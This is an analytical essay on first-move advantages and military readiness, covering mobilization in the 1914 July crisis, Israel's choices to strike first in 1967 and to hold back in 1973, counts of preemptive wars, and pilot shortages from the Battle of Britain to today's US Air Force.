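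Generals and ministers talked about delay in days and even hours. On 29 July Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that once German preparations began, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every 24 hours it delayed calling up reservists. The next day Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize because every hour's delay increased Russia's head start. A Russian general told Sazonov that Russia could lose the war before it had begun to fight. Bethmann Hollweg expected Germany to lose East and West Prussia, and perhaps more, if it fell behind.

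Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, was calmer and thought Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia because it would still finish first. He favoured moving first at other moments in the crisis, but his reasoning was sound. An army that mobilizes faster than its enemy can start later and still be ready in time, so speed can give a government time to negotiate as well as a reason to attack. Germany had little such time in 1914 because the Schlieffen Plan already relied on that speed to defeat France.

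Leaders also believed, with some reason, that an enemy could prepare in secret. During the Balkan crisis of 1912, the Russian army was horrified to discover that Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia, on the Russian border, without Russian intelligence noticing. Sazonov thought Germany could call up many of its men quietly by sending them personal notices. He also hoped that Russia could hide its own general mobilization, apparently unaware that the army would announce it on red posters in the streets. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera cites, describes how stunned officials at the Russian foreign ministry were when the German ambassador arrived with one of the posters.

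A delayed telegram made the fear worse in France. The French ambassador in Berlin reported on 21 July that Germany could take preliminary measures without anyone noticing, but for unknown reasons his message did not reach Paris until 28 July. Joffre concluded that Germany had been preparing secretly for at least seven days. The first German measures that Van Evera records date from 29 July, and Germany told France about them.

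Van Evera found that governments saw the first signs of most of their rivals' secret measures within roughly 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within one to two days. A government that moved first could therefore gain a lead of one or two days. If it would otherwise have been one or two days behind, moving first improved its position by two to four days, the largest advantage available.

Joffre estimated that a delay of one to two days would make France lose between 10 and 24 miles of territory, a serious loss but far from defeat. The estimate also depended on French defences being weak enough for a German army with a small head start to gain ground at a steady rate.

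Van Evera examines five steps that may have been preemptive: the Russian preliminary measures, the two Russian mobilizations, the French preliminary measures and the German attack on Liège. The governments tried to hide all of them except Russia's partial mobilization, which suggests they thought a head start was possible and worth having.

Yet leaders also delayed for political reasons. France held back its full mobilization until Germany had sent ultimatums to both Russia and France and so taken the blame. The Prussian war ministry was indignant that Germany had lost a day by not mobilizing on 30 July. Leaders would hardly have delayed for the sake of appearances if they had thought a single day would decide the war.

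Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure". He admits that direct evidence of motives is scarce, so he has to infer them from what leaders believed and did. His case is strongest for Liège, where the planners' own words show they wanted surprise. It is weaker for Russia and France, which also mobilized to warn their opponents and support their allies.

### The Russian army of 1917

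Germany's other motive was preventive, based on a shift in military strength expected over years rather than days. Russia's "Great Program" of 1913–14 was to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent and its officer corps by 29 percent over four years. Russia was also building railways in Poland that would bring troops to the German border faster. Germany would then have less time to defeat France before facing a larger Russian army in the east.

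German leaders discussed this openly among themselves. In May 1914 Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that he did not know how Germany could cope after that. He proposed a policy of provoking a war soon. Jagow wrote in July that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose. During the war Bethmann Hollweg conceded that it had been "in a certain sense" preventive. Austrian ministers made much the same argument about Serbia and Russia.

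Germany had helped to create the imbalance it feared, because its own army expansion after 1912 provoked larger ones in Russia and France. It wanted to fight before Russia completed its programme. The July crisis offered conditions Germany might not get again, because Austria-Hungary was certain to fight in its own quarrel and Britain might stay out.

Germany's long-term fear and Russia's haste to mobilize reinforced each other. A German government that expected to be weaker in 1917 was more willing to risk war in 1914. Russian generals knew of the German talk about preventive war, so they thought it dangerous to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone and saw a reason to hurry.

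### War by timetable?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable", and the American writer Barbara Tuchman described leaders who tried to back away while military schedules dragged them forward. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) reopens the question, with a main essay by the historian Marc Trachtenberg and replies from the political scientist Dale Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker.

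Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules took political leaders by surprise. Russian ministers knew their preliminary measures were dangerous, or they would not have hidden them. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended using clever negotiations to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. On 30 July France advised Russia to say it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. The aim was to get so far with preparations before Germany reacted that the Schlieffen Plan would no longer work.

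German intelligence saw enough of the Russian preparations to alarm the generals. Trachtenberg relies here on the historian Ulrich Trumpener, who showed in 1976 that the German army knew more about them than was apparent from the published diplomatic papers. In that light, Moltke's demands for action look more like a response to a plan that was failing day by day than eagerness for war.

Trachtenberg accepts part of the timetable argument. When Bethmann Hollweg learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization, he stopped assuming that Russia was bluffing. At 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Austria-Hungary negotiate. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, promised that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. By then Russia had ordered general mobilization. Trachtenberg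 calls the claim that this order cut short a diplomatic process that might have succeeded "largely correct".

He cautions against taking this too far, because leaders began serious talks only when the first mobilizations convinced them that war was near. Mobilizing can lead an opponent to negotiate, but it can also lead it to believe that war is unavoidable, and nobody can tell beforehand which effect will be stronger. This complicates any plan to make crises safer by banning military preparations, since governments also use these preparations to show that they are serious.

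The accounts disagree about the German response to the partial mobilization. Van Evera sees a decision to attack, while Trachtenberg sees a late attempt to back out. Both can be partly true because the German chancellor and generals were pressing in different directions. Van Evera himself thinks Germany tried to reverse course after 29 July, once it realized that Britain would probably fight.

Copeland agrees that timetables did not force anyone into war, but for a different reason. He argues that from late June Germany wanted a continental war, provided Austria-Hungary fought beside it, and preferred this even to a negotiated settlement that favoured Austria. France and Russia would rather have kept the peace, because Russia was growing stronger every year. They welcomed war in late July only because they thought Germany had made it certain and neither wanted to fight without the other.

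Copeland supports this with two puzzles. From December 1912 to March 1913, Austria-Hungary and Russia kept mobilized troops on their common border, but Germany restrained its ally and no war followed. In 1914 Germany urged the same ally on. Then on 1 August Germany declared war on Russia, although it expected fighting there to begin only weeks later. Copeland thinks it did so to prevent a last-minute settlement. He quotes Moltke's reaction that day to a report that Britain might keep France neutral. Moltke complained that now it only remained for Russia to back off as well.

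The crisis of 1912–13 is hard to fit into any mechanical account. Russia and Austria-Hungary had the same railways and reservists as a year later, yet stood mobilized for months without fighting. Rival mobilizations led to war only when Germany joined with a plan that began with an attack. The second puzzle is less conclusive, because the declaration may also be a sign that the government had lost control of its diplomacy.

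Trachtenberg answers the charge against Germany by pointing to similar thinking elsewhere. General Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August President Raymond Poincaré worried that Germany might accept American mediation and so survive as strong as ever. Copeland replies that most of this evidence comes from the very end of the crisis, when French leaders already thought war inevitable.

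According to Jervis, who introduced the debate, Schuker holds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers with little political power, and that only the German government acted on it. Schuker also argues that Germany had no good reason to be afraid, because it had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile after rearming. Jervis disagrees and finds German fears of a rearmed Russia fairly reasonable. All four scholars accept that German leaders felt this fear.

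The value of 1914 as a warning depends on which account is right. If Copeland is right, the main danger was a government that wanted a war soon, and slower railways would only have changed its plan. If Trachtenberg is right, governments that would have settled for less gambled with military preparations and lost. A few more days might then have mattered a great deal, because Germany and Britain were only just beginning to move towards a settlement.

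### The cult of the offensive

Van Evera finds that the leaders of 1914 had a mistaken faith in attack, which he calls a "cult of the offensive". This faith lay behind both the preemptive and the preventive motive. Without it, neither a two-day lead nor a larger Russian army three years later would have mattered much.

Most European armies believed strongly that attackers had the advantage. French doctrine treated attack as the only proper way to fight, and British officers thought that high morale could overcome firepower. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus rises to 10,000.

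The proof fails because the attackers still fire only two bullets for each one the defenders fire. It also ignores cover. If trenches make the defenders ten times harder to hit, the attackers' 2,000 shots are only as effective as 200, against 1,000 from the defenders. Faster guns then kill the attackers sooner, while they are still crossing open ground.

Railways let Germany begin its attack quickly, but they also helped defenders. Van Evera lists them with machine guns and barbed wire among the inventions that strengthened defence. A defending army falls back towards its own working railways and can use them to move reserves to any threatened point. The attackers leave their trains behind and continue on foot, along lines whose bridges the defenders have had time to destroy. In September 1914 Joffre moved troops by rail from eastern France towards Paris, which helped to stop the German advance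 at the Marne.

Van Evera thinks the Schlieffen Plan nearly succeeded only because the French plan was just as foolish. The French army attacked into Alsace-Lorraine, which France had lost to Germany in 1871. He argues that it would have smashed the German army at the frontier if it had stayed on the defensive.

Offensive plans also made it harder for allies to restrain one another. Grey wrote later that he could not reasonably ask Russia not to mobilize when Germany was better prepared for war. He also could not ask it to take only defensive measures, because all of Russia's plans were offensive. Van Evera sees this as one reason Britain had no clear request to make, though it would probably have sacrificed Russia's interests in the Balkans to keep the peace.

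The main objection is that the men in charge may not have believed in an easy victory. Trachtenberg cites the historian Stig Förster, who found that Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war against France alone would be long and exhausting. Some prewar general staff studies described the goal of surrounding and destroying the French army as unachievable. Keir Lieber's doubts about the technological balance as a cause of war also support this objection.

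This weakens the idea that Germany started the war because it was sure of winning. It weakens the narrower claim about time less, because Moltke could doubt that the plan would succeed and still think that each lost day made failure more likely. The preventive motive requires even less confidence, since a government may accept poor odds now if it expects worse ones later. But if the generals privately expected a long war, it is harder to explain why they valued a single day so highly by their faith in the offensive alone. The lack of any other plan may have mattered as much.

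### How far the railway comparison goes

Gavin compares railways with cyberattacks and finds the analogy imperfect, but some of his points apply to any technology that helps forces prepare faster. He describes railways as a facilitating technology because they delivered soldiers sooner, while the outcome of a battle still depended on the number and quality of those soldiers.

He also notes that rail mobilization was hard to redirect or reverse once begun. A force that could prepare as fast but stand down easily would still leave diplomats little time, though it would not commit its government in the same way.

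Gavin's point that a state could not hide its railways is consistent with the secrecy that leaders feared in 1914, because peacetime openness about what a state owns does not reveal when it will start to use it. German officers could count Russian tracks years in advance, but they needed about two days to be sure that Russia had begun its preliminary measures.

Gavin notes that Europe, with much the same railways, had come through dangerous crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911, over Bosnia in 1908–09, and during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Train speeds do not explain why diplomacy worked in those years and failed in 1914. Railways may still have affected how much room for error remained once the powers had decided to take greater risks.

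Gavin was struck by how few institutions Europe had for handling such a fast crisis. Opponents had no standing forum to explain their intentions, allies often did not know each other's plans, and soldiers and ministers in the same government kept secrets from one another, as the Germans did over Liège. He thinks better institutions might have kept the rivalries from growing into a world war, even without resolving them.

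## Israel in 1967 and 1973: strike first or wait

Twice while Moshe Dayan was defence minister, Israel had to choose between striking first and waiting. In June 1967 it attacked and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. In October 1973 its leaders learned before dawn that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, considered an air strike and decided against it.

In both years Israel relied on reservists. According to the minutes of a 1973 meeting published by The Jerusalem Post, they made up 75 percent of the army's strength. Avnery, an Israeli journalist and politician, writes that during a full call-up men disappeared from the streets, offices and factories, and the economy came to a halt. Egypt had a large regular army and could move its divisions without disturbing ordinary life.

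### Three weeks of waiting

On 14 May 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, mobilized his army and began sending 100,000 troops into the Sinai, the desert between the Suez Canal and Israel. *Israeli Air Superiority in the 1967 Arab-Israeli War*, by the US Air Force officer Jones (1996), describes what followed. On 16 May Egypt demanded that United Nations peacekeepers leave the border. On 22 May Nasser announced a blockade of the Straits of Tiran, Israel's shipping route to the Red Sea. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt, which already had one with Syria.

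Israel's generals wanted to attack. On 28 May 1967 the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, persuaded them to give diplomacy more time, after President Lyndon Johnson asked Israel not to start a war. By then the call-up was such a burden on the economy that the army sent some reservists home, according to the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *The "Waiting Period"*.

The CIA's *Memorandum From the Central Intelligence Agency's Board of National Estimates* (1967) had already pointed out on 26 May that Nasser only had to stand still to keep Israel mobilized, which its economy could not bear for long. Meir Amit, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, made the same argument in Washington a few days later. The CIA's *Views of General Meir Amit, Head of the Israel Intelligence Service* (1967) put it this way: "It is better to die fighting than from starving." Amit thought Nasser had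 not even needed the blockade, because troops in the Sinai were enough to ruin Israel, where the harvest was standing uncut in the fields.

The burden of staying mobilized can push a government towards war even if it expects no attack. Suppose a war would do a state 10 units of damage and each day of mobilization does half a unit. If its leaders expect the standoff to end within a week, waiting does at most 3.5 units of damage, and they wait. If they expect it to last a month, waiting does 15 units, and war looks less damaging. They could avoid both by sending the reservists home, but only if they trusted the enemy not to attack while the army was demobilized.

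Israel also thought its military position was getting worse. Amit told the Americans that Israel should have attacked a week or ten days earlier, while the Egyptian army was still on the move. Now the Egyptians had dug in, and an attack would probably cause twice as many casualties. The CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967), dated 3 June, reports a growing Israeli fear that Egypt might launch the first air strike on cities or airfields. The same day the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, cabled his ambassadors in the Arab world that Israel believed time was against it. In the cable, Rusk (1967) called reversing the mobilization on both sides "a great advantage", but had no way to achieve it. He also observed that both sides seemed confident of winning, so one of them was making a serious mistake.

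### The morning of 5 June

Israel could hide the hour of its attack, though not its mobilization. On 2 June, CIA director Richard Helms warned Johnson in a memorandum (CIA, 1967) that Israel could strike with little or no warning. Amit complained that Israel had lost the "moment of surprise" by waiting.

At 7:45 a.m. on 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft flew in below Egyptian radar. Egypt's morning patrols had landed, the pilots were at breakfast and the commanders were on their way to work, according to a Royal Australian Air Force summary. Jones writes that in less than three hours the Israelis struck 19 airfields and destroyed 318 aircraft on the ground and four in the air. They aimed first for the bombers that could reach Israeli cities, and destroyed all 30 of Egypt's long-range Tu-16s. To mass enough aircraft for the attack, they left only twelve to defend Israel.

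Syria and Jordan attacked around noon, and Israel struck their air forces that afternoon. By the end of the second day, Israel had destroyed 415 enemy aircraft, 393 on the ground, and lost 26 aircraft and 21 pilots. For the whole war, the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* lists more than 390 Arab aircraft destroyed on the ground and 60 in air combat, with 46 Israeli losses.

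These totals may be too high. In August 1967 the CIA could confirm only 256 of the 452 aircraft Israel claimed to have destroyed (CIA 1967). Adding likely losses in air combat raised the share to between 63 and 70 percent. The CIA also noted that Egypt had repaired, or soon would repair, about 100 damaged aircraft. Even by the lower count, the Arab air forces suffered disastrous losses.

The Israeli ground crews made much of this possible. Jones found that they could refuel and rearm a fighter-bomber in as little as seven minutes, and that some aircraft flew eight times a day. If missions last an hour, an aircraft can start three in three hours with a seven-minute turnaround, but only one with a two-hour turnaround. In the opening attack, 200 aircraft with fast crews could therefore fly as many missions as 600 with slow ones.

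Eight sorties per aircraft per day was a peak rate. The CIA estimated that some 240 aircraft could have flown 900 to 1,800 sorties a day at the start of the war, or roughly four to eight each. Jones's total of about 1,000 sorties in the first two days averages only about two per aircraft per day. But Israel had 96 percent of its aircraft ready for combat, a far higher share than the US Air Force has today, and its targets were close enough for missions of an hour or less. A foreign observer could have counted the aircraft on Israel's airfields without learning how quickly crews could prepare them to fly again.

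The Egyptians had also left their aircraft easy to destroy. The CIA found that most of the Arab aircraft were apparently fuelled and armed, so cannon shells set their tanks alight and the fire spread to others parked close by. Preparing an aircraft to fly at short notice therefore made it easier to destroy while it stood in the open. RAND's *Snakes in the Eagle's Nest* calls a parked aircraft "triflingly easy to destroy" compared with most other targets on the ground.

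### What surprise was worth

Israel might have won in 1967 without striking first. Before the war, CIA analysts told President Johnson that Israel could defend itself against simultaneous attacks on all fronts. The agency's August report cites another prewar estimate, that Israel would need 24 to 48 hours to control the air if it did not strike first. By that estimate, surprise spared Israel a day or two of air fighting and the aircraft and lives it would have lost.

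This was still a large benefit to Israel's leaders. They were worried about Egyptian bombing of their cities, and Amit expected even a victorious war to last three to four weeks, with about 4,000 military losses. A government that expects to win either way can be tempted to strike first if it expects that doing so would greatly reduce its losses.

Egypt recovered from the damage sooner than one would expect from its losses. The Israelis attacked aircraft and runways but left most repair shops and depots alone because they expected a short war. The CIA concluded that, morale aside, the Arab air forces could return to their prewar level as fast as new aircraft arrived. A raid on parked aircraft also leaves most of the trained pilots alive, so an air force with a foreign supplier can recover from it far sooner than from losing the same number of aircraft in the air.

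The world's air forces learned from the 1967 war and, according to RAND, have since spent billions of dollars on shelters and air defences. In the 1973 war Israel destroyed only about 30 Arab aircraft at their bases and more than 350 in air combat, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*. Better protection may explain part of the change, but Israel also did less damage at the bases because it did not strike first and needed its aircraft at the front.

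Some air forces have forgotten this lesson and still leave aircraft unprotected on the ground. The Air Force Times article *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back years, analysts say* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an Iranian missile destroyed a US E-3 radar aircraft, worth up to $500 million, parked in the open at a Saudi base. Ukraine had similarly struck Russian aircraft on the ground in 2025. In *Concrete Sky*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Walton and Shugart count more than 3,000 aircraft shelters at Chinese military airfields. Since the early 2010s, the United States has added only two hardened shelters and 41 lighter ones within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, excluding South Korea. Walton and Shugart warn that this gap could tempt China to start a war by destroying American aircraft on the ground.

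Concrete shelters are only one way to protect parked aircraft. Every Ukrainian air base is within range of Russian missiles, yet CEPA's *A Tale of Big Air Bases and Fat Targets* finds that Russia has rarely hit parked Ukrainian aircraft. The think tank attributes this to Ukraine moving its aircraft unpredictably, so that missiles miss them.

### Ten hours in October 1973

Israel's second decision took a single morning. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* reconstructs it almost hour by hour.

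| 6 October 1973 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:50 | An aide wakes the prime minister, Golda Meir, with a Mossad report that Egypt and Syria will attack that evening. |
| 08:05 | Meir, Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, discuss calling up reserves and striking first. |
| 10:15 | Meir promises the US ambassador that Israel will not strike first. |
| 12:00 | The cabinet meets, expecting war at 18:00. |
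| 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack. |

The warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian source, who put the chance of an attack at 99 percent. It gave Israel about ten hours, though its leaders thought they had fourteen. Neither was enough time to mobilize an army that relied on reservists. Elazar told the meeting that the army had not called up any reserves and needed at least 24 hours to bring them into action.

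The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry into the war, recorded that on 4 and 5 October several sources warned that war was imminent. Kipnis (2023) argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders, and that their political conduct beforehand mattered more than the failures of military intelligence. Meir's reactions fit both this view and the view that Israel was surprised, since she had expected the war but not at two in the afternoon. When the first call came, she said she had known this would happen, and when the sirens sounded, she said she was angry that the Arabs had surprised Israel after all.

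At the morning meeting Elazar wanted an air strike and a large call-up. He said he could destroy the Syrian air force at noon and Syria's anti-aircraft missiles within 30 hours, and that this would save many lives. Dayan rejected the strike, saying, "Not even five minutes before. Impossible." He also wanted to call up fewer men, because a full mobilization before the first shot would make Israel look like the attacker. Meir approved Elazar's call-up but put off the strike, which in practice meant rejecting it. "The heart is tempted, but we'll see," she said, according to minutes quoted by Ynet, an Israeli news site.

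### Why Israel held back

Meir expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days, and did not want Washington to be able to say that Israel had started the war. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two Israeli ambassadors that Israel should not start a war. The historian Tsoref also concludes that Meir and Dayan gave up a first strike to win American support.

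Whether the Americans stopped Meir from striking first was disputed almost at once. In a White House (1973) message sent on the day of the attack, Kissinger reported telling an Israeli diplomat that "there must be no preemptive strike". According to White House talking points from three days later, Meir had volunteered not to attack, and "We did not stop Israel from acting". The Israeli chronology supports the second account of that morning, since Kissinger telephoned only after Meir had given her promise. But she was following advice he had given long before, so he had already influenced her decision when he called.

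Dayan gave another reason when he told the meeting that this was not like 1967, because the war would begin at the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights, on land Israel had captured from Egypt and Syria six years earlier. An enemy that struck first would now hit soldiers far from most Israeli towns. By the logic of Schelling's threshold, waiting was easier to justify because a first strike would do Israel less harm than before.

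The strike might also have achieved less than Elazar hoped. A noon strike would have come only two hours before the Arab attack, and would have hit only Syria. By 1973 Egypt and Syria had far better anti-aircraft missiles. A CIA (1975) study found that these kept the Israeli Air Force from damaging Arab ground forces on anything like the scale of 1967, mostly by disrupting its attacks. Israel had detailed plans for destroying the missile sites, but according to *Airpower in 20th Century*, the planners had assumed the air force would have time to do this before it had to support the army.

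Meir regretted her decision the next day, according to Ynet's *2nd day*. The political benefit of waiting is harder to judge. Documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that Kissinger decided early in the war to send military aid, but nobody can know what he would have done if Israel had struck first. Waiting did not even protect Israel from suspicion. Egypt claimed that Israel had begun the war with a naval attack. The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* recounts that the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, who did not know about Kissinger's request, wondered aloud whether Israel's account was "part of an elaborate cover story".

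Israel relied on reservists who were expensive to keep in the field. In 1967 that expense gave Israel a reason to end the standoff by attacking. In 1973 it had not called them up, so it faced the first attack with a quarter of its strength. A force that cost little to keep ready would have eased both problems. It would also have let Israel put pressure on a neighbour by leaving its army in place, as Nasser did in 1967. If waiting is expensive for only one side in a crisis, that side still has a reason to act quickly.

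### How rare are preemptive wars?

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined how often fear of an attack leads to war. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the war of 1967. One of his explanations is the one Meir gave her cabinet, that a government suffers politically if it strikes first.

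The count of preemptive wars depends on how one reads motives, which is hard to do for 1967. Amit told the Americans that Nasser would not attack on the ground for the moment and would rather provoke Israel into firing first, though Amit thought a surprise Egyptian air raid very possible. Israel was also fighting over the blockade and the cost of its own mobilization. A strict reader could drop 1967 from the list, and perhaps 1914 too, since Van Evera called that war preemptive only in modest measure. Looser definitions give much larger numbers. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* puts the share at 19 to 33 percent of 79 major wars, depending on the coding rules, with a best estimate of 29 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from including preventive wars.

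Three cases are too few to support a precise rate. Even if the 67 wars were a random sample, three preemptive wars would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. Counting each war once also gives the First World War the same weight as a border war that lasted a few weeks.

A list of wars leaves out the crises that ended peacefully, so it cannot show how dangerous a first-move advantage is. Reiter's figure would be the same whether governments had seen a large advantage in moving first in six crises since 1816 or in a hundred. If three of six such crises led to war, the danger would be very great, but if three of a hundred did, it would be small.

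A first-move advantage can also contribute to wars that are not considered preemptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page based on the bargaining theory of war, agrees with Reiter that such advantages are rarely large enough to cause a war alone. It adds that even a small one narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, as in Fearon's model.

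## Pilot supply as a limit on air forces, from 1940 to today

According to the National WWII Museum's *The Battle of Britain*, British factories largely kept up with fighter losses in the summer of 1940, but the Royal Air Force (RAF) ran short of trained pilots. Egypt had the opposite problem after the 1967 war, when it had pilots but few aircraft.

### Britain in 1940

*Going downhill* (Moore, 2021) shows that the RAF's pilot shortage began before the war. New squadrons and new training schools needed the same modern aircraft and experienced pilots. In 1938 the RAF expected to be 720 pilots short by April 1940 and wanted eight more flying schools. It settled for four because the instructors would have had to come from front-line squadrons. Of its 2,500 reserve pilots, only 200 were fit to join a unit immediately.

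During the campaign in France in 1940, the RAF lost almost 280 fighter pilots killed, missing or captured. In late May it cut the final course, in which new pilots learned to fly a Hurricane or Spitfire, from four weeks to two. In June it shortened earlier stages too, which cut the whole programme from 28 weeks to 21. In August it planned a third round of cuts. Lawrence Pattinson, the head of Flying Training Command, warned that pilots with only 120 flying hours would not be fit to fly operational aircraft and would have more accidents, but other officers thought him reactionary.

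The Hurricane and Spitfire squadrons had 893 combat-ready pilots on 1 August 1940 and 828 at the end of the month. The RAF calculated that heavy fighting used up 108 trained pilots a week, or about 470 a month. Its operational training units produced an estimated 260 a month.

On 7 September 1940 the head of Fighter Command, Sir Hugh Dowding, told a meeting that his force had to prepare "to go downhill". He turned 19 squadrons, about a third of the total, into training units. According to his despatch in The London Gazette (1946), each kept only five or six combat-ready pilots and gave the rest to the squadrons doing most of the fighting. He thought the training units could still handle unescorted bombers.

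The scheme kept the number of combat-ready pilots in Fighter Command steady, with 1,046 at the end of July and 1,042 at the end of October. But Dowding needed to hold out only until autumn weather ruled out an invasion, and the scheme's drawbacks appeared later. In early 1941 most new pilots reached their squadrons with fewer than 20 hours in an operational fighter, although Dowding's successor thought they needed about 50.

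### How Germany and Japan ran out of pilots

Germany and Japan began the Second World War with some of the best pilots in the world and expected to win quickly. *Want Combat Airpower?* (Penney, 2025) compares their training with that of the United States. The comparison of German and Allied training hours comes from the conclusion of historian Williamson Murray's *Strategy for Defeat* (1983).

| Air force | Training at first | Training later | Result |
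|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | At least as many hours as the RAF gave, until late summer 1942 | Barely half as many hours as its enemies gave, in late 1943 | Lost 65 percent of its fighter strength every six months until the end of 1942, and 250 percent in the first half of 1944 |
| Japan | More than three years, with 70 percent of candidates failing | Two to six months in 1944 | Lost 366 aircraft in the air over the Marianas in June 1944, against 30 American |
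| United States | Nine months, with 140 hours of instruction | Seven months, still with 140 hours | Could send experienced pilots home to teach |

Losses can exceed 100 percent because the enemy also destroys the replacements. Murray describes a "vicious cycle" in which Germany cut training to fill empty cockpits, lost the new pilots faster and then had to cut training again. Germany also sent instructors into combat, which left fewer people to train new pilots.

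Cutting training is tempting because it can enlarge a force for several months even if it shrinks it later. Suppose an air force has 1,000 pilots, loses 10 percent of them each month and trains 100 replacements, so its strength is steady. It then shortens the course from nine months to six, and the same schools turn out 150 pilots a month. If the new pilots are twice as likely to be lost, the force grows for about four months, to roughly 1,100. After eleven months it is back to 1,000, and it eventually settles at 750, where monthly losses equal the 150 new pilots. Cutting the course enlarges the force permanently only if losses rise by a smaller proportion than output. A commander who needs the larger force for only a few months, as Dowding did, may still be right to cut the course.

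Producing more aircraft did not solve Germany's pilot shortage. Its factories built an average of 981 aircraft a month in 1941, 1,296 in 1942, and more after that. Yet Murray counts 1,369 front-line fighters in May 1940 and only 1,561 in January 1944. He cites an American estimate that the effort Germany spent on its V-1 and V-2 missiles could have produced 24,000 fighters. Germany probably could not have trained enough pilots to fly them.

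Poor training was only one cause of the German losses, since the Allies were also building far more aircraft. Accidents are better evidence of its effect than combat losses, because they depend less on the enemy's numbers. In the first half of 1943 the German fighter force lost as many aircraft to non-combat causes as to combat. Experience also kept pilots alive. Of the 107 German pilots who shot down more than 100 aircraft, only eight joined their squadrons after mid-1942.

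Japan did not change its pilot training until 1943, after it had lost many of its best naval pilots at Midway and Guadalcanal. By then it was also short of fuel for practice flights, and new pilots had orders not to attempt carrier landings.

The United States escaped the cycle by expanding early and using civilian flying schools. Its army air corps trained 184 pilots in 1937, and by the end of the war more than 250,000 had graduated. An expansion on that scale needs airfields, instructors and years of work, and the United States had the time because an ocean separated it from its enemies.

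### American pilots today

In 2022, the US Air Force set a target of 1,500 new pilots a year. It had not trained that many since 1991, when it had two more training bases, Everstine writes in *Debrief*. It was on course to reach the target in fiscal 2026, partly by sending students to civilian flying schools first. Ryan reports that these students now start military training with about 120 flight hours instead of 30. Future fighter pilots then train on the T-38, a jet trainer some 60 years old, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Boosting readiness*.

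The target works out to 29 pilots a week across all US Air Force aircraft types, including transports, whereas Britain's fighter squadrons alone needed 108 a week in 1940. The comparison is rough because a modern air war would involve fewer, more expensive aircraft, but nothing suggests that the present system could replace heavy losses within months.

Graduates then need to gain experience in a squadron, and the number of flights limits how many newcomers a squadron can take. A typical American fighter squadron of 24 aircraft has 30 pilots. An inexperienced F-16 pilot must fly at least nine sorties a month, and an experienced one eight. Penney thinks 16 would be better. Newcomers also have to fly with supervision, which takes up flying time that the supervising pilot could use for other training.

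The last official figure was about five and a half sorties per pilot per month, in fiscal 2023, according to Stassis. At that rate a squadron of 30 pilots flies 165 sorties a month, enough for 18 of them to fly the nine they need. Sending the squadron more graduates would leave each pilot with less practice. The more recent figure of one sortie a month is weaker evidence because it is an estimate by John Venable of the Mitchell Institute, based on conversations with commanders and pilots, and covers only jets that are not deployed.

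The Air Force flew about 1.01 million hours in 2025 and says it needs 1.3 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Requests 1.1M Flying Hours in 2027* attributes the shortfall partly to a shortage of mechanics, spare parts and working aircraft. Pilots are therefore scarce partly because aircraft are. Penney argues that retiring fighters makes the pilot shortage worse because it leaves fewer cockpits in which pilots can gain experience. In some places, aircraft are scarcer than pilots. After a long pause in F-35 deliveries, one F-35 pilot asked a senior officer "what pilot shortage?", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders*.

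Lee, Breau and Erhardt write in *Aerospace America* that Chinese fighter pilots fly more training hours a year than American ones, but they give no figures. They also say that training a fighter pilot takes millions of dollars and years of experience, and they think the United States cannot afford to train as many pilots as a future war might need.

Experienced pilots are also free to leave. Penney quotes a senior officer saying that only 45 percent of fighter pilots stay when they have the choice. Simple Flying's *Why The US Air Force Is Short 1,000 Fighter Pilots* (2026) reports that the shortage persists despite a $50,000 retention bonus. The planned growth of the fighter fleet would add to the shortage, since 460 more fighters at 1.25 pilots per aircraft would need another 575 pilots, many of them experienced enough to lead and teach.

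Penney works for an institute affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes American air power, and she recommends a larger air force. Her account of the shortage agrees with the Air Force's own figures, but her claim that the service is "on the verge of collapse" goes beyond them.

### A long war or the first days?

An air force starts a war with the crews it has already trained. A shortage of new pilots therefore limits how well it can replace losses or grow, but has much less effect on what it can launch on the first morning.

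American staffing supports this. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *2024 Air, Space & Cyber—Pilot Shortage* (2024), an Air Force official says the service tries to fill every pilot's post in its operational, training and test units and accepts gaps elsewhere, many of them in staff jobs for pilots well into their careers. The United States could thus be 2,407 pilots short and still have crews for almost every fighter fit to fly tonight, but it would later have few spare pilots to send forward.

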